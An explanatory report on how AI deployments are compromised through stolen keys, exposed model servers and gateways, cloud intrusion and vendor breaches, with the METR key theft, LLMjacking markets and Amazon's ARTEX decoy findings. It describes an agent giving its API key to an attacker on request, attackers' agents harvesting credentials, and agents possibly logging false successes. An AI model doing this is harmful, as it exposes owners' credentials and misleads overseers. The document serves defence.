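# Cyber-compromise of AI systems: stolen credentials, exposed interfaces, cloud intrusion and vendor breaches in high-consequence use

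## What an AI deployment depends on, and what a break-in can change

Cyber-compromise of an AI system means that someone gains unauthorized use of part of the system, or of a service it relies on. The part may be a secret key, a server, a cloud account or a supplier's software. The model, the trained program that turns a question into an answer, can remain unchanged. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reserves the term "AI system" for the whole assembly of hardware and software, in which the AI is one component connected to sensors, data storage and many other parts.

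How much a break-in matters depends on what people use the system for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. The paper points out that the same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and that the second use carries far greater risk. A deployment of even a very ordinary model is safety-critical if a wrong, late or missing output can injure people or interrupt an essential service.

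### One request, from the screen and back

Suppose a hospital doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic and asks an AI assistant on the ward computer whether it clashes with the patient's other drugs. (Real arrangements vary, but the parts of this example are common.) She signs in with a password and a code from her phone, through a sign-on service the hospital buys from an outside company.

The assistant is an application from a medical-software vendor. It gets the patient's drug list from a separate records service by presenting an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in a user's account at another service without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard for these tokens. A later draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), explains why they are used. When users gave their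 password to each outside application, a break-in at any one of them exposed the password and all the data it protected. A token instead has a scope, which limits what its holder may do, and a lifetime.

Next the application searches the retrieval store, a collection of documents that supplies the model with material for its answer. The store holds drug guidelines and the hospital's own protocols. It is in the hospital's account with a cloud provider, and the application reads it by assuming a cloud role, an identity in that account with a list of permitted actions. This step depends on two suppliers, the cloud provider and whoever publishes the guidelines.

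The application then combines the question, the drug list and the relevant guideline passages into one text and sends it to an AI gateway, which is software that forwards requests from applications to several model providers. The gateway's supplier may be a company or a handful of people who maintain a free package. Programs send each other requests through interfaces called APIs, usually with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and usually determines what it may do and who pays. The application uses one key to access the gateway, and the gateway uses another to access the service of the company that hosts the model. The gateway often stores the keys for all its model providers. The hosting company computes an answer, which returns through the gateway and the application to the ward.

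One question about one antibiotic has used five credentials, if the cloud role counts as one, and seven suppliers.

An operator at a water plant who asks why the pressure in a main is falling would rely on much the same path, but the readings would come from operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. The *operational technology* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also lists building management, fire control and the systems that lock and unlock doors. An assistant that can only read from OT is very different from one that can also send it commands. The second kind is often an agent, a model-driven program that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. Smith and Ingram describe an agent that reads network logs, spots anomalies and starts countermeasures with little or no human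 involvement.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Every step on that path involves two separate checks. Authentication, as NIST defines it, verifies the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation comes afterwards and, in one of NIST's definitions, verifies that the requested action is approved for that particular caller. A hospital receptionist who signs in with her own password passes the first check, but the system should still refuse to let her prescribe.

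A stolen key passes authentication because the service checks only that the key is valid and cannot tell who is using it. Only authorisation then limits the damage, and in AI systems that limit is often loose. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to particular hardware, identifies several recurring failures in five incidents that involved coding agents or developers' credentials. Any program running alongside the agent could read its secrets, and those secrets worked from anywhere. They permitted far more than the task required and stayed valid long after it ended. The services the agent used could not distinguish its actions from those of its human owner.

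The same paper cites a count of 5,205 open-source MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which connect agents to tools and data. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, whose tokens have defined scopes and lifetimes.

### Four ways in

Security specialists classify the damage from a break-in by which of three properties it affects: confidentiality (data stays secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) and availability (the service works when someone needs it). Integrity deserves the most attention in an AI system, because a changed document or setting can produce wrong answers that are as fluent as the right ones, whereas an outage is easy to notice. Smith and Ingram argue that intruders' aims are shifting from the traditional ones of gaining privileges and moving through a network towards slowing an AI component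 down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate.

**Stolen credentials** let an attacker log in as somebody else. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, in 2025, and an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. Of the 24,008 secrets that the survey found in MCP configuration files, only 2,117 were valid. A thief who has only a model key can run queries at the owner's expense, which is called LLMjacking. Someone stole such a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. LLMjacking can also use up the owner's quota, but it does not by itself change the answers that the owner's users receive.

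**Exposed interfaces.** The attacker finds a server that outsiders can use, either because nobody switched authentication on or because the software has a flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. Testers uploaded a malicious playlist file, and the flaw let them make the server send requests to internal resources, an attack called server-side request forgery. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network. Neither the attack nor the fix involved the model. Careless settings are at least as common a cause as flaws. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems reported by developers of AI projects, counts 182 reports about deployment and infrastructure, most commonly insecure defaults and users' misconfigurations.

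**Cloud intrusion.** An attacker who gets into the cloud account can look for roles with wider permissions and assume them one after another. In a hypothetical case, a role that can write to the hospital's retrieval store would let the attacker change the maximum dose in a guideline, and the assistant would then quote the false figure to every doctor who asked. With a read-only role, the attacker could copy the guidelines but not edit them.

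In a **vendor breach**, the attack arrives through software or a service that the victim gets from someone else, which specialists call a supply-chain compromise. Smith and Ingram describe a late-2022 case involving PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software, using the same name as a genuine PyTorch component kept elsewhere. The standard installer preferred the public copy, so developers who installed PyTorch's nightly test version got a program that collected usernames, home-directory files and environment variables, and sent them out. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, so this kind of breach easily leads to the first route, stolen credentials.

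These routes often combine in this way, and they differ in how far they reach. The table below lists possibilities, not recorded events.

| Route | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Opens whatever records, files or logs the credential covers | Allows changes only if the credential carries permission to write | Uses up quota or budget; cancelling the key also stops the owner's service |
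| Exposed interface | Returns stored prompts, documents or internal addresses to strangers | Lets strangers change settings or swap the model, if those controls are open too | Lets strangers crash or overload the server |
| Cloud intrusion | Gives copies of the retrieval store and of other keys | Allows edits to documents, instructions or the choice of model | Allows deletion, or locks the owner out |
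| Vendor breach | Exposes the vendor's copies of customers' data, or the customers' own keys | Sends altered software or documents to many customers at once | Takes the service from every customer while the vendor cleans up |

None of these routes is specific to AI. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches of every kind, and the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%, while third parties were involved in 48%. Credential theft had been the most common way in for every earlier edition, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

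### From a break-in to an injury

A break-in causes physical harm only if three more things happen: the system's output changes or stops, a person or machine acts on the changed output or goes without the missing one, and no independent check catches the error in time. These conditions are the test for every compromise of a safety-critical deployment, though a case that doesn't meet the first may still be a serious theft of data or money.

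The later steps matter because a break-in can lead to injury only if it changes the output, someone then acts on that output, and every check then misses the change. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the probabilities of these steps, each given the steps before it, the probability of injury is at most $pqr$. If each were one half (an invented figure), at most one break-in in eight would lead to injury. But the three probabilities tend to rise together, since a tired operator in an emergency is more likely to follow bad advice and less likely to have a colleague free to check it.

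*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, describes a hypothetical case that meets all three conditions. An electricity grid operator uses a vendor's assistant to sort incidents and support decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker compromises one of those sources upstream, and during a disturbance the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The human operator, short of time and worn down by alerts, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The action stresses neighbouring systems. Other tools reuse the same false information, and containment takes longer.

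A pharmacist who reviews the doctor's prescription is an independent check on the assistant only if she consults something other than the same corrupted guideline. A spring-operated pressure-relief valve is a better check because it doesn't rely on documents. When an output is missing, the equivalent protection is a safe fallback, the state or manual procedure to which a system returns when a component cannot be trusted or reached. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", with narrow permissions, human approval for consequential actions and a way to undo them. Each of these measures limits the harm after a break-in has succeeded. Giving an agent authority over equipment removes a safeguard, because no one reviews its output before it acts. In the water plant, the risk therefore depends largely on whether the AI advises operators or controls equipment directly, which the 2025 guidance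 on AI in industrial control addresses.

There is little evidence on how often the whole chain runs to its end. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their survey, 157 dealt with what AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do and only 23 with how failures spread from one system to another. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades. Survey data mostly cover only the first condition. In IBM's figures for 2025, reported in ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, 13% of organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications; the effects included broad data compromise (60%) and operational disruption (31%). Disruption can mean delays in a billing office or on a hospital ward, and these figures do not measure injuries.

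### Attacks on the model itself

There is a large research literature on a different kind of attack, which leaves the keys and servers alone and works on the model through its inputs. In the classic version the attacker takes a picture $x$ that the model classifies correctly and computes the gradient of the model's error $L$, that is, how the error would change with each pixel. He then nudges every pixel a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the error grow:

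$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The new picture looks the same to a person. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example of such an input, found by a related method, in which a model mistakes a school bus for an ostrich.

Computing that gradient requires the model's internals, which most commercial systems do not expose. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the mathematical attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger pipelines. Smith and Ingram go further, writing that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system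 are "often more practical to achieve" than the mathematical ones.

This further step is weaker than it sounds, because Smith and Ingram are "assuming cyber access", and getting access is most of the attacker's work. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, whose "simple tactics" include much besides intrusion. One of the Apruzzese case studies, as Bullwinkel and colleagues retell it, examined 100 web pages that may have slipped past an AI phishing detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or stretched the logos, so the pages were still crafted inputs, though made by hand. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also judges gradient attacks impractical, but it covers only network intrusion detection, where an outsider can neither see the model nor send it trial queries.

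The two kinds of attack also overlap in systems with a retrieval store. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model may follow them because it does not reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text. An intruder who can write to the store can plant such text there, or can simply plant false information, which requires no hidden instructions.

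The best figures on frequency come from a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, sponsored by a company that sells security products. IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of them reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, and that the most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). If those shares refer to the organisations with AI breaches, each represents only thirty-odd cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the most expensive incidents were attacks on the model itself. Inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million. Ordinary intrusion may well be more common than these attacks without being more expensive.

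## The theft of METR's model key and the trade in stolen access

On 31 August 2026, METR reported that an attacker had stolen one of its API keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of model access in three weeks (METR, 2026). METR often tests models before their developers release them, so its staff handle keys and heavy model traffic every day. This is the victim's own account, but METR's security consultant, Calif, separately assessed the damage and confirmed the findings.

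### An agent that gave up its key

The stolen key was outside METR's own systems, on a personal EC2 instance (a computer rented from Amazon) where a researcher was running agents. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet for people who signed in through Google. The application on it was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model from instructions in ordinary language). When its login check stopped working, the application "failed open", letting everyone in when it should have refused everyone until the check was repaired. It gave no sign of the fault, and for several days anybody who found the address could use the agents.

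METR suspects that the attacker found the address in certificate transparency lists, which are public records of websites' security certificates. By searching the newest entries for words related to language models or agents, an attacker can find new, hastily built applications that probably hold a model key.

The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent supplied it. Any agent that can read its own key can disclose it in this way. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine. SSH is the usual tool for logging in to a remote server, so this gave the attacker a second way in that would have kept working even after the login page was fixed.

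The stolen key gave access only to models that any paying customer can use. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to those keys. METR's investigation found no compromise beyond the one key. Of the two checks described earlier, authentication failed completely, while authorisation worked except that nothing limited how much the caller could spend.

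### Three weeks without an alarm

Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. Most organisations would notice a bill that large, but METR received none because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore treats the figure as the credits' commercial value, not a cash loss.

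The traffic didn't look strange either, because METR's evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and price model use. Its staff were also used to rate-limit errors, which a provider sends when an account exceeds its per-minute allowance. Many of these errors were spurious, especially with unreleased models, so a few more attracted no attention. METR's internal usage dashboard might have helped, but at the time it did not show refused requests to all users.

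METR could not have set a spending cap on the stolen key, because at the time there was no way to limit keys of this type. The loss was therefore the rate of spending multiplied by the three weeks METR took to notice. A cap would have limited the loss however long that took. For example, a monthly cap of $50,000 (an invented figure) would have stopped the thief after about 42 hours at the average rate, and sooner if METR was using the same allowance. It would also have stopped METR's own work on that allowance, which would have led somebody to look for the reason. But a cap has to be higher than the owner's heaviest legitimate month, so it would protect an organisation with METR's pattern of use less than a small clinic with steady use.

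Once METR realised the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's machine, shut the machine down, revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential involved. It has since added spending alerts to keys where it can. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it and act, but it does not cut off the service.

### From one report to a market

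The name LLMjacking comes from a 2024 report by Sysdig, a cloud-security company. Attackers had broken into a server through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and taken the cloud credentials they found there. They then ran a script that could test credentials against ten AI services. For Amazon's model service, the script requested an answer with an impossible length of −1 tokens. The service returned an access-denied error if the credentials had no access to the model and an error about the length if they did, so the attackers could tell whether the credentials worked without paying for an answer.

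Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day is a worst case and not anybody's bill. It assumes that a thief uses the full allowance for Claude 2, then a leading model, of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four cloud regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

$$500 \times 0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = 46{,}080$$

METR's average was about 62% of that estimate, though for different models at different prices, so the estimate was at least the right order of magnitude. A small customer's daily bill has also come close to it. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose usual monthly bill was $180. In February 2026, someone used their key for Google's Gemini models over 48 hours, running up a bill of $82,314, or about $41,000 a day. The figures come from a Reddit post by one of the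 developers. Google held that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

Sysdig also found signs of how thieves sell such access. Some of the requests carried the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, a server program that forwards buyers' prompts through a pool of accounts without showing them the keys. The program's stated policy is to refuse any Amazon key whose owner logs prompts and answers, so turning on that logging may deter some thieves as well as provide evidence.

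By 2026 this had become a regular trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers both the theft and the sale of credentials. In one case an intruder in an organisation's cloud account used an AI coding chatbot to build a group of agents that scanned other systems for flaws and collected credentials. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the campaign took less than six hours from planning to execution and compromised thousands of credentials. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, observed it from the victim's side. Separately, Google's researchers found a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, and a system for sorting and checking them. The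 size of the whole trade can't be estimated from this one server.

Google's monitoring of underground forums found that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts both grew during 2026, and that the average advertised price per account more than doubled. Demand presumably grew faster than supply, but these are asking prices, and the average could also have risen because sellers were offering more expensive products. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article on the same report, lists coding agents such as Devin among the accounts in demand, alongside Claude and Gemini. It adds that password-stealing malware now searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain paid keys in readable text.

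Even at the higher prices, stolen access is cheap. According to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, told the *Financial Times* that sellers offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a subscription costing $200 a month would sell for $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Hultquist also warned that a thief's use can go unnoticed at a company that has just installed AI systems, because the company expects its computing use to jump. METR had long been a heavy user, and it missed the thief's use for much the same reason.

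### React2Keys and the keys that suppliers hold

Attackers can collect keys in bulk because web applications store so many of them. Between 9 and 19 November 2026, an attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers in a campaign that the security firm CloudSEK named React2Keys. React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web toolkit, let the attacker run programs on the servers without logging in. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* notes that a fix had been available since December 2025.

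The attacker found targets in the same kind of public certificate records that METR suspects its thief used. Software checked six of these records every three minutes, according to Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026), so a new website could become a target within minutes of getting its certificate. After a break-in, the attacker's tools copied the secrets, tested the AI keys by sending requests to the models, and ranked everything by likely value. The tools saved valid AI keys even when the account had run out of credit, in case the owner paid for more.

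TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that of roughly 54,000 stolen credentials, 2,989 (about 5.5%) were for AI services, 7,777 for cloud services and 7,778 for databases. So although the campaign made heavy use of stolen AI accounts, most of the credentials it stole would have been useful for older kinds of crime.

CloudSEK took its totals from the attacker's records, chiefly a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. These records are better evidence than an extrapolation from a sample, but the secrets in the log may no longer work. In the survey of MCP configuration files that *Agent Authenticator* cites, fewer than one in ten secrets were valid. The number of servers also overstates the number of victims, since Clubic reports that more than 400 organisations were affected. CloudSEK sells threat intelligence, and it benefits from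 reporting large numbers, as Sysdig and Google do.

Earlier campaigns through the same flaw were smaller. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco's researchers counted at least 766 compromised systems in one. Researchers from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks documented another, with more than 900 successful break-ins, after finding the attacker's server. AI-provider credentials were the largest single category stolen in that campaign, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, so their small share in React2Keys may not be typical.

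When a supplier stores keys for many customers, one breach can expose them all, even if the customers made no mistake themselves. In October 2026 intruders broke into Railway, a company that hosts applications, and obtained the means to decrypt the settings in which customers keep their keys. *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill*, published by Under30CEO, gives Railway's estimates of about $740,000 in unauthorised AI use and at most 100,000 exposed customer workspaces. Railway has promised to pay any charges that the AI providers refuse to refund, a much more generous response than the Mexican developers received. A few days earlier, attackers had taken keys from OpenCode, a coding tool that manages its users' credentials for several AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) puts the resulting charges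 at hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 per affected user.

### What a stolen key could do to a hospital

The victims in these cases lost money, computing capacity and secrets, but no injuries were recorded. The same thefts could affect a hospital or a water plant in other ways, most directly by using up its quota. Suppose a hospital's account has the allowance in Sysdig's calculation, 500,000 tokens a minute, and each question about a prescription takes 5,000 tokens once the application has added the drug list and the guidelines. The account can then answer 100 questions a minute. If a thief takes 95% of the allowance, the whole hospital can ask only five questions a minute, and the other doctors get an error or a long wait. The answers that arrive are still correct. How dangerous the missing answers are depends on whether the doctor has a pharmacist to call or a printed guide within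 reach.

The provider may also cut off the account when it detects the theft. Okta, which sells sign-in services, reports that some AI providers log affected users out and remove their payment cards. This helps a private subscriber by limiting the bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who found $25,000 of charges for usage he had not authorised. But if a provider did the same to a hospital's account, the ward assistant would stop working at a time the hospital had not chosen, and the hospital might have to contact the provider's support desk to restore it.

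Whether the thief can read anything depends on what else the credential opens. METR's key gave access to public models and no more. Some model services also store uploaded files or past conversations, and a key with permission to list them would expose whatever patient details they contain. Cloud credentials usually reach further. ITmedia describes an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, in which the attacker began with a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed by mistake and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. There the attacker:

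- switched on Google's paid AI service and set up other AI software, including the gateway LiteLLM, with access open to the internet
- searched the victim's database for tables containing more keys
- ran a retrieval system over the victim's own data
- requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, at the victim's expense.

A thief who steals an account for its computing power may also use it to read documents, and an owner who notices only an unusual bill may not think to check for this.

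The victim may also be blamed for what the attacker does. The provider's records identify a caller by its key, so a thief's activity appears under the owner's name. The React2Keys attacker used victims' subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help extend the campaign, and the agents in Google's six-hour case sent their traffic from the victim's network addresses. A hospital in that position might have to prove that it was not attacking others and restore its assistant at the same time.

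### Cancelling a key without stopping the service

The standard response to a stolen key is to revoke it, but the provider then refuses the owner's requests as well as the thief's, because both carry the same key. If a hospital uses one key for its ward assistant, discharge-letter program and appointment system, revoking it stops all three. Each stays down until somebody installs the replacement key, which takes longest for an application that everyone has forgotten.

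In routine rotation, the planned replacement of keys, the owner avoids interrupting service by running two keys side by side. Staff create the new key, move each application over, check that it works, and only then revoke the old one. After a theft, the thief can keep using the old key during this overlap. At METR's average rate, each hour would cost about $1,190. A hospital might reasonably pay that to keep its ward assistant running if the stolen key gives access only to a model, but it should not wait if the key also gives access to patient records. Waiting also does little to keep the assistant running if the thief is already using up the quota.

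Giving each application its own key makes the choice easier. If somebody steals the appointment system's key, the hospital can revoke it without stopping the ward assistant. Separate keys also show which application unusual traffic is coming from, which would have shortened a search like METR's. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security-testing firm BreachLock, recommends in Global Security Mag that customers combine separate keys for each project with spending caps set at the provider. The combination matters more to a hospital than to a software company, because a thief who reaches a single cap for the whole account stops every application, including the ward assistant. If each key has its own cap, only one application stops. Separate keys help less when the provider applies one usage quota to all of an account's keys. In that case, the ward assistant needs its own account or a reserved allowance.

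Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. According to Biometric Update, NIST advises that credentials for AI agents should be issued dynamically, work only for the intended recipient and last only as long as the task requires. At the average rate, a key that expired after an hour would have been worth at most about $1,190 to METR's thief, instead of $600,000. Short-lived keys are also less disruptive to revoke, because an application that fetches a new key every hour can already replace one, and nobody has to remember where the old key was stored.

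But expiry only helps if the thief cannot also fetch the next key. METR's attacker had installed an SSH key on the researcher's machine and could have returned for each new model key as it arrived. The React2Keys attacker also installed an SSH key on the servers in that campaign, so patching React2Shell does not by itself remove the attacker's access. The owner has to remove that access and then replace every secret that was on the machine.

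Shutting systems down as a precaution also disrupts work. In May 2026, after a warning that hackers were targeting it, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Attackers had been probing its systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the newest models, and METR believes they obtained nothing that was not already public. A research organisation can stop work for such an investigation, but a hospital could switch off its AI assistant only if doctors had another way to check prescriptions.

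## Model servers and gateways left open to the internet

An attacker can use a model server without a stolen key if the server accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Many organisations run models on their own machines to save money or keep data private, often with Ollama, a free program that downloads models and makes them available to other programs through an API. Ollama requires no login by default, and its API lets callers download, create and delete models, so a stranger who reaches the server can do much of what its owner can. The missing login does little harm on a laptop that accepts only local connections, but it becomes a serious risk when somebody tries to give colleagues access and accidentally exposes the server to the whole internet.

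*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of these servers. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed nearly 20,000, while another research team observed 152,137 over 362 days. The larger figure is cumulative, so it includes servers that were open only briefly, and it may count a server twice if its address changed.

### How strangers get in

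Gateways and the programs people use to build AI applications usually have a login, but it may not protect them. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) lists the weaknesses that Amazon saw attackers looking for that autumn. The attackers looked for administrator passwords or master keys that the owner had never changed from the default, unfinished installations that the first visitor to complete the setup can claim, and management pages with no login.

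Software flaws can expose a gateway even when it requires a login. The gateway One API had a flaw that let some requests skip the login, and by mid-November nobody had named a version that fixed it. The security firm Check Point found that a read-only user of LiteLLM, another gateway, could reach the administrator's functions and take over. A second LiteLLM flaw let attackers redirect requests to their own server and capture the providers' keys. According to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*, version 1.83.9 fixes both LiteLLM flaws, but other AI products include LiteLLM, so an organisation may be running an old copy without knowing it.

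A company can also leave a model open through a public chatbot. The chatbot's web page, which might be about orders or appointments, passes visitors' text to a backend, the program on the company's server that calls the model. If the backend accepts requests from any program, people can bypass the page and use the model for anything. A project called Chipotlai Max did this to the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot, turning it into a free model for coding tools.

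*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 similar projects that drew on 64 AI services. Developers had created 93% of the projects in 2026. The researchers first collected 100 candidates by hand from GitHub, search engines and forums. They kept the 76 that obtained free answers through a service's own website or app and offered them to other programs through a separate API. They then used the features of those 76 to search GitHub for more.

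All 64 services already offered some free use, such as trials or free allowances. The study therefore shows how people exceed the limits on free access, not how many paid services strangers can use without paying. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model. In 83.2% of them, the project sent requests directly to the service in the same form as the service's own page or app. In 19.1%, the project could select or rotate accounts, so someone with several accounts could use several allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Hou and colleagues reported their findings to the providers.

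Much of this involves no break-in, because each request can come from a valid free account. But strangers who did this to a hospital's appointment chatbot could use up a quota it shared with the ward assistant.

### Eighty-four days of decoy traffic

Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama's API but ran no model, to find out what strangers do with an open server. The decoys ran from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of what a visitor had done, updated its list of models to match, and could answer simple sums. All four paused before replying, as a real server would.

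They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. The researchers grouped the requests by the function each caller asked for, then sorted the model names and prompts by pattern-matching and by hand.

| What the caller asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the models: download, upload, creation or deletion | 3,983 | 1.4% |

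About a fifth of the traffic therefore went beyond asking what was on the server. Around three-quarters of the requests for output were sums, greetings, or instructions to repeat or reverse a piece of text, which are quick ways to check that a model works. Only 19 prompts asked for dangerous content such as drug recipes. Some of the requests for information may have been a criminal's first look at a target, but Shodan and other legitimate scanners send the same kind of request, so the traffic cannot give an overall figure for attacks.

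Some of the rarer requests were hostile. Callers tried to read files containing passwords and cloud keys, install cryptocurrency miners, and tie up the machine with huge inputs or endless answers. They tried to create a model under the name of an existing official one in 29 requests, and to insert a message asking for a Bitcoin donation in another 27.

The request totals are a poor guide to how many people were involved. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all the requests the four decoys received. One decoy also received 3,593 of the 3,832 requests to download a model. The decoys' design affected the counts too. The two with fixed replies received 203,303 requests and the two more responsive ones received 87,584, although similar numbers of addresses visited each kind. Elzer and colleagues link the difference to automated programs that kept retrying.

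Decoys also reveal little about what follows a successful attack. These decoys had no usable keys to steal, no other machines to reach and no legitimate users whose requests might have gone unanswered.

### How soon they arrive

Amazon runs a much larger decoy network called MadPot. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. A few busy scanners could account for much of the increase in attempts against AI software, as they did for much of the traffic in the Ollama study.

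The time before the first attack is the more useful figure for a defender, because a single attacker can be enough to compromise a server. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit an AI flaw fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, when the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. An owner who puts a server online in the morning and adds a login that afternoon may well be too late. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports Amazon's advice to have authentication and network controls in place before the server goes online.

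Attackers are just as quick to use what they find. In the blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes a test with fake cloud keys that raise an alarm when used. He and a colleague left the keys in configuration files that their decoys gave to anyone who asked. On 29 August, a visitor took 17 sets of keys and, within ten seconds, tried them on Amazon's cheapest generative model. Over six days, visitors using the same method took 53 sets.

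### The ARTEX campaign

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to search for weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer released it on GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* explains that the user gives ARTEX a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out with hacking tools. ARTEX has no model of its own, so somebody has to pay for the model access it needs at every step.

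Some attackers' agents used model servers that were actually Amazon's decoys. An agent has to send the model its instructions and its record of earlier steps, so Amazon received both. The records described hundreds of targets. The attackers looked for the gateways LiteLLM, One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API. They also looked for application builders and chat programs, including Dify, FastGPT, Langflow, RAGFlow, Open WebUI and LobeChat, and for Ollama servers.

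Gateways are especially valuable to a thief because one unchanged password can give access to accounts with several AI providers. If one provider cancels its key, the others still work. The agents tested the keys they stole and put the working ones in a shared pool, and the models that ran the agents were charged to those keys. The agents also graded each finding. Level 1 was only a lead, level 2 was a key that worked, and level 3 had produced something measurable, such as readable data or a balance to spend.

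Amazon warned that some targets in the records may not have been breached, and it could not verify every outcome. The agents wrote the records themselves, and an agent might list a target before trying to breach it or report a success that never happened.

Press accounts differ on when the campaign ended. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November 2026, while Columbus Post reports that the agents contacted the decoys until mid-November. According to a post by Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, the decoys captured the agents' requests from 3 October to 5 November. "Mid-November" probably comes from the post's publication date, 13 November. The attackers may have continued after the captures stopped.

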